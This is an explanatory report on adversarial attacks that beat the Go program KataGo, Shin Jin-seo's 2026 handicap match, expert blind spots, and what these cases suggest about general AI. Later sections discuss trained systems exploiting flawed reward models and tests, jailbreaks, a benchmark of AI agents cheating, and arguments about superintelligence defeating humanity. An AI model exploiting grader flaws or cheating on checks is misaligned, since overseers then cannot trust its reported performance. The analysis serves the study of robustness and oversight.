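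A program can do well by one definition and fail another. The program that came out of the nine rounds did fairly well by the third definition against the new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits, because the program soon beat it when given more search. But the program failed the other two definitions, because the adversary took little compute to train and won by exploiting mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

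### Other kinds of network and training

Changing the type of network has not solved the problem so far. Tseng's transformer was also vulnerable, and ResTNet, the mixed network that Ju and colleagues built, has been tested only against the old adversary. ResTNet did better against that adversary than a convolutional network and, unlike the nine rounds of training, also improved ordinary play. On the full-size board, it won 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional network, and its accuracy on ladders was 80%, compared with 59%.

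Other researchers have changed how a program chooses its training opponents. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top human level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of programs, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The league resembles the nine rounds of attack and defense, except that many attackers and defenders improve at the same time. Training is therefore less likely to depend on a single adversary that has stopped improving, but it takes more computation.

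Poker programs have used a method called counterfactual regret minimization. After each decision, the program calculates how much better each alternative would have done, which is called that alternative's regret. It then chooses moves in proportion to their accumulated regret. Suppose it is playing rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and it loses with rock against paper. Paper would have done 1 better and scissors 2 better, so next time it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If two programs keep playing each other this way in a two-player game like poker, their average play approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

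Libratus, a program using this method, beat professional poker players. The method is difficult to apply to games with as many positions as Go, because it requires tracking regret throughout the game. DeepMind's DeepNash used a different method to approach unexploitable play in Stratego, a board game in which players can't see what each other's pieces are. Tseng and colleagues note that Stratego has 10<sup>175</sup> times as many possible games as Go, so size alone should not rule out something similar for Go.

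They suggest trying both DeepNash's method and populations of programs. No published study appears to have done this with a strong Go program and then trained an adversary against it. The successes in StarCraft, poker and Stratego were mostly against people or other programs trying to play well, so they do not show how the successful programs would fare against an adversary like the one trained to beat KataGo.

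*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) compared card-game agents that were closely matched when they played each other. Against an opponent trained to exploit them, their results were 28 points apart, a gap the paper attributes to search. Each defense was tested in only one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

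In the most recent detailed account of the problem, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the looped positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, and expects that it will still misjudge some large loops with the right combination of features.

KataGo has changed a good deal since the last attacks. Its training site announced two strong new networks in March and April 2026 and began using the larger one for self-play. In one week that summer, 30 volunteers contributed about 133,000 training games. If a few tenths of a percent of training games still start from special positions, that is several hundred games a week.

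KataGo 1.16.5, released in May 2026, mainly fixed bugs. That summer, KataGo made a larger change by introducing networks based on transformers. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It does not mention loops. Tseng's experiment gives no reason to expect a transformer to be immune, although his network was much weaker and had not trained on Wu's special positions.

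KataGo's published ratings can't settle the question either, because they come from games among its own networks, and those games don't include deliberate cyclic attacks. *CheatBench* (2026) used KataGo version 1.18.2 in September, but as an opponent in a test of whether AI agents cheat. The agents started from favorable positions and played at most eight moves, too few to build a loop and surround it.

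The May 2024 KataGo network is the most recent one known to have faced an adversary trained specifically against it, and it lost 56% of those games at 65,536 visits. No such test of the 2025 or 2026 networks appears to have been published.

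## How do these strengths and failures differ from those of the best human players?

People often picture a program that beats every human as a human genius with more of the same talent. If that were right, several things should be true of KataGo:

- Its skill should be fairly even. A player who handles the hardest fights better than any professional should also handle the easy ones.
- Its mistakes should come in positions that strong players find difficult.
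- Players far below its level should have almost no chance against it.
- One painful loss should teach it to avoid the same trap.

All of this is roughly true of top human players. Measuring the gap between KataGo and the best human in ordinary play makes it easier to see how far it holds for KataGo.

### Shin Jin-seo's match

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with two handicap stones. He told Kim Eun-young (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, that he had chosen these terms because he expected to struggle even with the extra stones.

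White also received only half a point of komi. In Lantz's interview *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse values the whole advantage at about 18 points, and press estimates ranged from 17 to 18.5.

Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. Yangcheng Evening News reports that KataGo could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Twenty seconds was probably still enough for tens of thousands of visits.

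| Game | Result | Points Shin gave up, from a lead of 18.5 |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Shin resigned | All of them |
| July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
| July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

In game 1, KataGo approached one of Shin's corners from an unusual distance at move 3. Shin said afterward that the move made all his preparation useless and that he felt like asking for a restart. According to Morse, Shin thought the move meant KataGo was trying to trick him, played too cautiously, and then overcorrected by starting a fight in the center. After his slightly wrong move at move 90, he had to kill a group of white stones there. He failed, and later lost a large group of his own. The game lasted 245 moves (Lee Bok-jin, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*).

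Two days later, Shin changed his plan and opened game 2 with the Flying Dagger, the long corner sequence that had once troubled Go programs. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the sequence filled a large area early and left KataGo less of the board on which to catch up. Shin knew the moves by heart, partly from studying programs. KataGo had no information about what he had memorized, so it could not avoid an opening that suited him. A fight still broke out in the middle of the game, and for a while Shin thought he had lost it.

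Game 3 had little fighting. Morse says Shin deliberately gave up some points to keep the position simple. Over his roughly 110 moves, Shin lost an average of only about 0.06 points per move relative to KataGo.

Seven points is also close to normal komi, but Morse rejects the inference that Shin could have held his own in a game with no handicap beyond Black's first move. A player with a large lead can choose safe, simple moves that would be too slow in an even game. Shin told Kim that he did not consider the result a win over AI, and that even games were still too hard for humans.

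Some headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. That article's opening also calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Kellin Pelrine. Kang Seong-jeon (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, likewise headlines a comeback against KataGo without mentioning the two stones. After game 1, Lee Bok-jin's headline understated KataGo's win by describing AI as a wall that even Shin could not get over, without saying that he had started with an 18-point advantage. Cheon Byung-hyuk (2026) did include the two stones in the headline, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

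### What two stones can measure

At the start of game 3, KataGo gave Shin a 99% chance of winning, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). That estimate assumes that both sides play about as well as KataGo. A professional with the same lead usually still loses to a strong program. Morse says Tencent's program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, and that the few who beat it rarely win by more than 3.5 points. Shin had said he never won with two stones in practice and needed three to have a chance.

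By that standard Shin did extremely well, but three games give only a rough idea of his chances. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least two of the three only about 3% of the time, so Shin's chance per game was probably higher than 10%. The result fits a 30% chance about as well as a 90% chance.

The handicap a person needs also depends on how the program plays when it is behind. KataGo has an optional mode for handicap games. Morse explains that it comes from training games in which one copy had more search visits than the other, which taught the stronger copy to try aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. Without this mode, KataGo plays as if its opponent were equally strong, so it avoids moves that lose points against the best replies, even when a riskier move would be more likely to confuse a person.

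Morse understood that the organizers had turned down some of these features, and he thinks KataGo might otherwise have won game 2. He could not explain the strange approach in game 1, which looked like a result of handicap mode and would be very unlikely without it. The sponsors have discussed using stronger settings next year.

Such settings can matter a lot in chess. In a game at knight odds, the program starts without one of its knights, which is worth about three pawns. Grandmasters long won these games easily, even against engines far stronger than they were. They exchanged pieces until the extra knight decided the game. The engine chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would reply accurately, so it did little to make this difficult.

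Developers trained a version of Leela Chess Zero specifically for odds games, in which it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. It has regularly beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. It sets traps and plays some moves that a precise reply would refute, because a person often won't find the reply in time. Its success comes from suiting its play to human opponents, and a stronger ordinary engine might do worse in these games.

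Lantz makes a similar point about poker, where an unexploitable strategy wins less money from a drunk tourist than one that takes advantage of the tourist's mistakes. KataGo's two-stone games with Shin therefore probably understate the handicap he could be given by a program trained to exploit a weaker player's mistakes.

### Where the genius picture fails

Game 1 and Pelrine's games are a good test of whether KataGo's skill is consistent, because they all depended on whether a surrounded group could escape capture. Against Shin, KataGo had to save a group in the center. The coach of the Korean national team said that Shin had almost no chance once he had to kill it to win, because programs are so good at rescuing weak groups. Against Pelrine, an earlier version of KataGo lost a large group that several simple moves would have saved. A professional who could save the group in Game 1 would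 not have lost the one that KataGo lost to Pelrine.

KataGo's strengths are also not quite where people expect. Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage lay in judging the positions at the end of the calculation. A human may read out two lines correctly and see that one wins by about seven points and the other by about nine, but be unable to tell which is which. This is one teacher's impression of three games, though it agrees with what KataGo's developer said about move 37, where the difficulty was also in judging the result.

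Most of KataGo's mistakes are consistent with seeing it as a genius. Morse describes errors that lose a fraction of a point in very complex positions. Shin sometimes rejects KataGo's recommendations in commentaries on his own games because he believes they are wrong, but a person needs to be about as good as Shin to do that with any confidence.

Losing a loop is different because the danger is simple by human standards and the mistake can lose more than 100 points. If loops count as difficult for KataGo because its training contained so few of them, a person can't tell from the board which positions are difficult. KataGo's estimates of its winning chances are no guide either, since they often stay above 99% until just before the capture.

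Morse believes KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, provided the perfect player doesn't know which mistakes KataGo is prone to make. Without that condition, the claim would be hard to reconcile with the cyclic adversary, which plays like a novice but has beaten KataGo by more than 130 points.

Weaker players' results are the hardest to fit on a single scale of strength. Shin needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo, while Pelrine gave it nine stones and won. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares Pelrine's level to that of an international master in chess, well below the best professionals. If handicaps measured a single kind of strength, Pelrine would be about 11 stones stronger than Shin, but Shin would beat him easily. They played different versions of KataGo, but the difference between versions is far too small to explain this.

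Ratings fail in the same way. The Elo formula gives the expected score of a player rated d points below an opponent as

1 / (1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>).

The adversary scored 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which is stronger than any human, but it loses to a weak amateur on the team that trained it. In the discussion of the post, this team member calculated what such a score would mean against a human. A score of 3.5% corresponds to a gap of about 580 rating points, so a player who scored that against the world's top human, then rated 3828, would be rated about 3245 and rank among the top 250 in the world. By this calculation, the adversary should play at least as well as a top professional.

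People and programs also respond differently to losing. Shin changed his strategy between July 17 and July 19. KataGo's network stays fixed during a match, so Pelrine could keep winning with the same plan. KataGo did open game 3 differently from the first two, presumably because of the small amount of randomness in its search. Its developer can retrain it between matches, but retraining stopped only the original attack and left KataGo open to others that a person would have recognized as the same trick.

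### Is KataGo superhuman?

According to the title of the LessWrong post, there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong amateurs can beat the best ones. Its author first wrote that Go was no longer "solved". Readers objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go on a full board, and the author agreed to change the title.

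One reader objected that Pelrine had not really beaten KataGo by himself, because he carried out a strategy that a computer had found after a great deal of training. The reader imagined querying a perfect simulator of Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him, and thought it would be borderline whether a person who used the result had beaten Carlsen.

The author replied that chess players already prepare for opponents with computers and get the credit when they win. Nobody can memorize a winning answer to every possible move, so the player has to take a general idea from the computer and work out how to apply it. But the author accepted that if two silly opening moves somehow gave Carlsen a stroke, playing them would not count as beating him at chess.

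Pelrine had to adapt his plan to each position, so his games are well within that limit, and it is fair to say that a human beat KataGo. That doesn't show that KataGo isn't superhuman, because the two sides meant different things by "superhuman".

KataGo is clearly superhuman in average-case strength. The attack team reportedly estimates that, with 512 visits per move, it is more than 500 Elo points above the highest-ranked human, who would score at most about 5% against it in even games. Shin's opinion of even games also suggests that KataGo is stronger.

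The KataGo that Pelrine faced was not superhuman in worst-case robustness. An amateur could beat it repeatedly with a plan he could explain to others, and nobody knows a comparable plan for beating Shin. The version Shin faced is harder to judge. Morse says the cyclic attack played no part in the match and would no longer work. The original attack no longer works, but the larger loops that beat the May 2024 network might still work.

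In a post, one writer suggested talking about Go more the way people talk about StarCraft, where a program can reach the top level without anyone assuming it has no weaknesses. For most purposes, it is enough to call KataGo superhuman in ordinary play.

### Blind spots in human experts

Human experts also make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. In game 2 of a match against the program Deep Fritz in Bonn in November 2006, Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, made a queen move he had been planning for some time and overlooked that the program could checkmate him on the next move. He said afterward that he had checked the line repeatedly, had not felt tired and could not explain what had happened. A knight on an unusual square protected the mating queen, so he may have missed the pattern because it is rare.

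Kramnik's mistake resembles KataGo's failure with loops in that the position was simple, he was confident, and the pattern was uncommon. But he said that nothing like it had happened to him before, and nobody found a way to make him repeat it.

Psychologists have induced another blind spot in expert chess players. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, gave players positions that could be won by either a famous checkmating sequence or a shorter but less familiar one. The players had to find the shorter win. Many strong players saw the famous sequence and missed the shorter one, although players of similar strength found the shorter win when the researchers changed the position so that the famous sequence no longer worked.

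The familiar idea reduced the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. In a companion paper, *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked players' eye movements. The players said they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares relevant to the solution they had already found.

The mechanism is similar to a network applying a rule that nearly always works, but the damage is much smaller because the players still found a win. The familiar idea also blocked better players less, whereas Tseng and colleagues found that as their Go networks got stronger, they became more vulnerable to the cyclic adversary.

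*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) tested whether images altered to fool computers also affect people. The researchers altered photographs slightly so that several image-recognition networks misclassified them. They then showed people each photograph for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong one.

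In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time pressure. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither contained one. People chose the version the researchers had altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

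These effects on people are weak. A network may confidently classify an altered photograph of a vase as a cat, while a person still sees a vase. But the effects show that an attack designed on networks can influence human perception, and that people may not notice.

### Is the comparison fair?

No human player has been tested the way KataGo was. An adversarial program trained by playing about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo, which could not learn from the games. A professional who plays 100 serious games a year would need 10,000 years to play that many, and would notice what the opponent was doing long before then.

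Nobody knows a simple way to beat Shin, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that none exists. Nobody knew one for KataGo either until researchers trained a program to look for it. Morse thinks finding such weaknesses in KataGo is rather pointless, because a search for Shin's mistakes would also turn some up.

The LessWrong post predicts that an adversary trained on a simulated Carlsen would find flaws, but that only another top grandmaster could exploit them. This is a guess, but the history of human play gives it some support. Players competing for titles and prize money have studied one another's games for centuries and found many weaknesses in particular opponents, but none that lets a novice beat a world champion. But this search would probably miss a weakness in positions that almost never occur, which is where KataGo's was.

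A test that prevents players from adapting would also be unfair to people, because adapting is part of a player's skill. If a trick did beat Shin once, he could think about it overnight, ask other players and avoid it the next day. An opponent who beat him once would therefore gain much less than one who found a reliable way to beat KataGo.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (its performance). This distinction helps sort the failures, since a machine may fail a test because of how the test is set up, just as people who know a language well still make slips when they speak. Firestone therefore recommends giving people and machines the same constraints before comparing them.

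*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) shows that people and machines can seem to differ partly because they were given different tasks. Neural networks had confidently labeled images as objects when the images looked meaningless to people. The labels seemed absurd, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of names and could not answer that an image was meaningless. When people had to guess which name a network had chosen, they often guessed right.

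Kramnik's blunder was a failure of performance, not knowledge. He knew what checkmate was and would have found that mate instantly in a puzzle. For KataGo, extra search is a rough way to distinguish these two kinds of failure, because it gives the program more opportunity to use what it knows. More search solved many of the shallower traps but not the hardest ones, whereas breaking the loop could correct the network's evaluation. Together, these results suggest a gap in what the network had learned, not merely a slip.

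The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) that people who compare machines with humans often measure the machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability, a habit he calls anthropofabulation. They treat a machine's error as proof that it lacks understanding but excuse similar human errors as lapses.

Even a genius can overlook something simple, as Kramnik did in his game. Not every beginner would necessarily save the loop, and those who do may just be lucky. People also misjudge a two-headed dragon at first.

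The difference remains despite Buckner's warning about comparing machines with an idealized human, because real amateurs can look at the loop positions that KataGo lost and say how to save them. People may still have equally bad weaknesses that nobody has been able to search for.

The knight-odds version of Leela is probably the closest thing in either game to an adversary trained against people. It exploits typical human mistakes and beats grandmasters from positions that should be lost. But this takes precise calculation, and a novice who studied its games could not beat a grandmaster at knight odds. By contrast, Pelrine learned the cyclic attack against Go programs from game records and then won without a computer's help.

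## What do the game cases show about more general AI?

Writers on AI often use chess and Go programs to reason about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The programs are useful examples because they are much stronger than people, who have spent years playing against them. But board games are simpler than most of the world, which limits their lessons for more general AI.

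### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, describes a puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves. He can only guess which move is strongest, and he would make the same guess for a weaker grandmaster. Yet he believes Kasparov is the better player. But he can predict the result, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and expects him to be good enough to achieve it.

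He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he is confident they will arrive. To be confident of that, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* makes the idea more exact. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the forecast of the game's result is very different.

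For example, suppose the observer can't tell which moves are blunders and gives them a total probability of 10% on every turn. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has a 1 − 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or 98.5%, chance of making at least one blunder, while Deep Blue will avoid nearly all of them. An unexpected move from RandomBlue is therefore probably a mistake, but one from Deep Blue is probably a good move that the observer missed.

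The If Anyone Builds It web page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* extends its argument about Stockfish 17 to AI acting in the world. It claims that the smarter such a system is, the harder its actions are to predict, but the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal.

This is a strong argument against picturing a superintelligence as a human genius. Someone who works out how to stop the plan a clever person would make has prepared for only that plan, and a more capable system might well choose another. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, adds that people may not recognize a good plan even when they see it. Someone in the 11th century who saw the design of an air conditioner would dismiss it because they wouldn't know how pressure affects heat. The professionals' first reaction to move 37 was a mild example of this.

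Human plans are still useful in this argument as a minimum estimate of how well the system will do. If a person can think of a way for the system to reach its goal, the system should do at least as well, unless the plan has a flaw the person missed.

### When a strange move is a mistake

In his AlphaGo article, written mostly after the program's second win, Yudkowsky argued that if a professional preferred one move and AlphaGo played another, people should conclude that the professional was wrong. He compared spotting AlphaGo's mistakes to spotting a profitable pattern in stock prices by eye.

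Then AlphaGo lost game 4, and he added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the article. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few were actually stupid.

His article gives a good test of whether a program has a known weakness: can someone predict a systematic difference between the moves it will play and the moves that would win? Kellin Pelrine could do that with KataGo because he expected it to leave a surrounded loop of stones undefended.

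Yudkowsky thought chess programs had passed this stage years earlier, so that nobody could find a flaw in their play by eye. That is nearly true of ordinary games, but fortresses are an exception. The LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes an engine that rejected a solution to a chess problem and suggested another line. When the author stepped through that line, the engine changed its evaluation to a draw, because the extra material it had counted on could not be turned into a win.

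How much to trust the program over an expert depends on the position. Suppose the program blunders on one move in 1,000, and an expert objects to 90% of its blunders and 5% of its good moves. Out of 1,000 moves, the expert will object to about 51, and only about one of those will be a blunder, so the program is nearly always right when they disagree. But if the expert knows of a kind of position where half of the program's moves are blunders, and objects at the same rates there, those objections will be right about 95% of the time.

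### What a board game leaves out

Chess and Go make it unusually easy to predict that the stronger player will win, because the rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can practice as much as its developers can afford. A system that negotiates treaties or designs factories can't replay its attempts millions of times, and it has to act without knowing everything that matters. In Yudkowsky's comparison to a friend driving you to the airport, such a system may be like a friend who is an excellent planner but doesn't know the city.

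Because people know all the rules of Go, Yudkowsky expects the game to leave less room for incomprehensible strategies than the real world does. He expects a superintelligence to surprise people more in areas they understand poorly, such as the human brain.

He is probably right that people have overlooked more good plans in such areas. But the system would have to learn how those areas work before it could find the plans, and experiments may be slow.

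The goal is also less certain outside games. Everyone knows that a chess program is trying to win, but the developers of a more general system may not know exactly what goals it has learned. Arbital argues that some predictions are still possible without this knowledge. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it was built to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

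A much more skillful player can also lose from a bad enough starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that superintelligence "is not omnipotence", using the example of AlphaZero playing without its queen. The post puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. Losing a queen, worth roughly ten pawns, would lower its rating to about 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should win easily.

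The conclusion is reasonable, but the conversion is unreliable. By the same arithmetic, AlphaZero without a knight would still play at about 2,900, better than any human, yet grandmasters easily beat ordinary engines at knight odds. Only the version of Leela trained for such games has turned the result around, so the outcome also depends on whether a program has learned to play against people when it starts with less material.

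A commenter in the forum discussion *Can you offer more explanation for …* objects that Stockfish can't edit the file that stores the position or take its opponent's wallet, whereas a superintelligence might. On this view, a game program shows only the minimum that people should expect from a superintelligence. But the commenter assumes these wider abilities, so the objection isn't evidence that a real system would have them. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats whether AI that turned against humanity would succeed as an open question.

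### Do people keep a chance?

Huan Zhang, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, thinks the attacks on KataGo matter mainly because they show that people don't fully understand the AI systems they build. An amateur can beat a program that is stronger than every professional, so perhaps people could also find a way to beat a superintelligence. But Zhang says the attacks might only superficially suggest that people will keep important advantages for some time.

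Yudkowsky used the term "Kasparov Window" for the period when a machine is superhuman in some ways but a person can still learn to exploit it. After game 4, he suspected that the window might be wider than he had thought. People could still exploit KataGo for years after it became superhuman.

Nobody found KataGo's weakness with loops just by playing against it. The researchers who discovered it needed a lot of computation, a frozen copy of KataGo and the ability to run its network on any position. People might have no such access to a hostile system, and the system might change after its first loss.

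They might also get only one attempt, and a method that rarely works would then be of little use. Pelrine failed more than 20 times with one form of the attack on the December 2023 network before he won.

Keeping attackers away from a system may not protect it completely, though, because they might be able to practice on a similar one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Adam Gleave and colleagues, reports that a Go player on the attack team needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the cyclic attack to Leela Zero.

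A system that learned during the contest would be harder to beat repeatedly. Gleave and colleagues think detecting an attack and learning from it may be easier than having no weaknesses to begin with. But attackers would also gain some control over what the system learns, which they could use to mislead it.

The weakness must also affect the result. The LessWrong post on chess problems points out that Stockfish misjudges some positions but still beats any human, so an AI system wouldn't have to outperform people at every task to be dangerous. Fortresses rarely save a human player because the engine usually wins before one can form. Loops were much more useful to Pelrine because he could cause one to form in most games and win by capturing it.

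### Flawed systems as graders

People might benefit from a weakness in a hostile system, but they also rely on systems that have weaknesses. Developers use some AI systems to train or check others. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

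Gleave and colleagues argue that the reward model is in much the same position as KataGo. Training reinforces whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. The model being trained can learn to exploit these errors without intending to deceive anyone, just as the Go adversary exploited a flaw in KataGo without any awareness of doing so.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* attributes the problem to KataGo's concept of a liberty, which seems to be slightly wrong but agrees with the real one in almost all normal play. An opponent can enlarge the small difference until it decides the game. A reward model's concept of a good answer could be wrong in the same way.

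A new Go program trained to reach positions that KataGo rates as winning might learn to build large loops that are about to be captured. It would then get high scores for losing positions.

Real graders have made comparable errors. Gleave and colleagues report that reward models for language models give high scores to gibberish, and that developers therefore penalize the language model for straying too far from its earlier behavior. Human graders can also be fooled, as when training produced a system that only appeared to grasp an object.

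The risk depends on how developers use the second system, which Gleave and colleagues call the helper. These are their own subjective ratings:

| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores answers | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance in judging work that people find hard to judge | Medium | High | High |
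| Training by imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated imitation of a model that can consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tests and inspection tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is safer because the main system gains little by exploiting a flaw, but imitation alone reaches only about human ability. Tests are safer when developers don't train on the results. Even then, developers who change a system after each failed test and retest it may end up with one that passes because of a flaw in the test.

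The comparison with KataGo is limited because the adversary trained against a fixed program, while developers can correct a reward model during training if they notice that it is wrong. Gleave and colleagues agree that such corrections help. They help least with work that people can't judge well, which is where AI graders would be most useful. KataGo's history also shows that a correction may fix one example of a flaw and leave others.

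Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a bad answer fools each of three graders 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools all three 0.8% of the time, but if they share a flaw, the figure could be close to 20%. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo came from different developers, but all three misjudged loops. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend combining different kinds of checks, such as adversarial tests and inspecting a network's internal workings. They also recommend preventing the main system from consulting those checks freely.

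### Do more capable systems have fewer holes?

Tseng and colleagues' defenses all failed against new adversaries, even though Go should have been a favorable place to build a robust system. They note that an opponent can make only a limited set of moves, that the programs are far better than people at ordinary play, and that the game is about resisting an opponent. In the Scientific American article, Gleave says that if researchers can't solve the problem in Go, they have little chance of soon fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to provide information its developers trained it to withhold.

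The comparison between KataGo and a jailbroken chatbot is only partly convincing. KataGo was trained to win and lost a game it was winning, whereas the chatbot was trained both to help the user and to refuse some requests, and the attacker exploits the conflict between those aims. A chatbot's developer can also add a separate filter or suspend an attacker's account, while KataGo had to answer every move. Still, both systems can behave well in ordinary use and fail when someone searches for an input that breaks them.

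More capable systems are often harder to fool. Gleave and colleagues cite evidence that image classifiers become more robust with broader initial training, deeper networks or more data. But robustness can improve much more slowly than ordinary accuracy. The best image classifier they cite got 91.0% of ordinary pictures right. The best method with a mathematical guarantee against very small pixel changes reached 77.8%. That fell to 54.6% when the permitted changes were three times as large but still invisible to people.

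For future systems, it matters how fast errors in ordinary use and errors under attack each fall as the systems grow. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training cuts a system's errors in ordinary use by half but its errors under attack by only a tenth. If the error rates start at 8% in ordinary use and 80% under attack, three such increases bring them to 1% and 58%. The system would be safer in both respects, but a user who saw only its ordinary errors would have less and less warning of its errors under attack.

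The history of encryption offers some hope that defenders can eventually win. Gleave and colleagues point out that attackers broke most early ciphers, and in 1999 broke the Data Encryption Standard, which was introduced in 1975. Its successor, adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice when Gleave and colleagues wrote in 2023. They think a similar breakthrough for AI is possible but hard to predict. A later safety report quoted by the University of Edinburgh found that better understanding of models' internal workings had helped both attackers and defenders, "without a clear winner".

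### Learning from human text

Language models learn from a huge variety of human writing, whereas KataGo learned from its own games. That variety might help them avoid KataGo's particular problem, but it may not be enough. The Go networks that Ju and colleagues trained on human games also misjudged loops, because loops are rare in those games too. Human text could similarly leave a language model with rules that fail in unusual cases.

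Learning from people also doesn't limit a system to what people would do. AlphaGo estimated that a human would be very unlikely to play move 37, but it played the move because later training had taught it to value the resulting position. Developers likewise train language models further after the models have learned from human text.

An exchange in July 2026 shows how uneven such a model can look. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had just used its language model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. When Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude whether mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, Claude replied that it was still open and that nobody had found a counterexample.

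This mistake is weak evidence of a KataGo-style blind spot, even though it looks absurd. The discovery was only days old, so it was probably missing from Claude's training data, and a mathematician who had been away that week could have made the same mistake. KataGo, by contrast, had all the information it needed on the board. Both were confident, which is a more telling similarity. Claude told Cook that the premise of his question was wrong, when it could have said that its information might be out of date.

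### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

Alpöge announced his result in a casual social media post. Monash Lens quotes the post, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx", in the headline of an article about how it has mathematicians rethinking AI.

The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the whole map, so two different inputs could never give the same output.

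The counterexample takes three numbers and returns three. Its determinant is always −2, yet three inputs give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). The inputs are (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The last number in the output comes from the formula

2z<sub>1</sub> − 3z<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub><sup>3</sup>z<sub>3</sub>.

For the first input, every term is 0. For the second, the sum is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and for the third, it is −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0. The other two formulas are longer but just as easy to check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and other computer-checked versions appeared on the day of the announcement.

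Finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The map's three formulas have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, and about 1,300 of its coefficients had to be zero. Three general formulas of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao writes that the construction looks like "a massive miracle" in this form and that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it.

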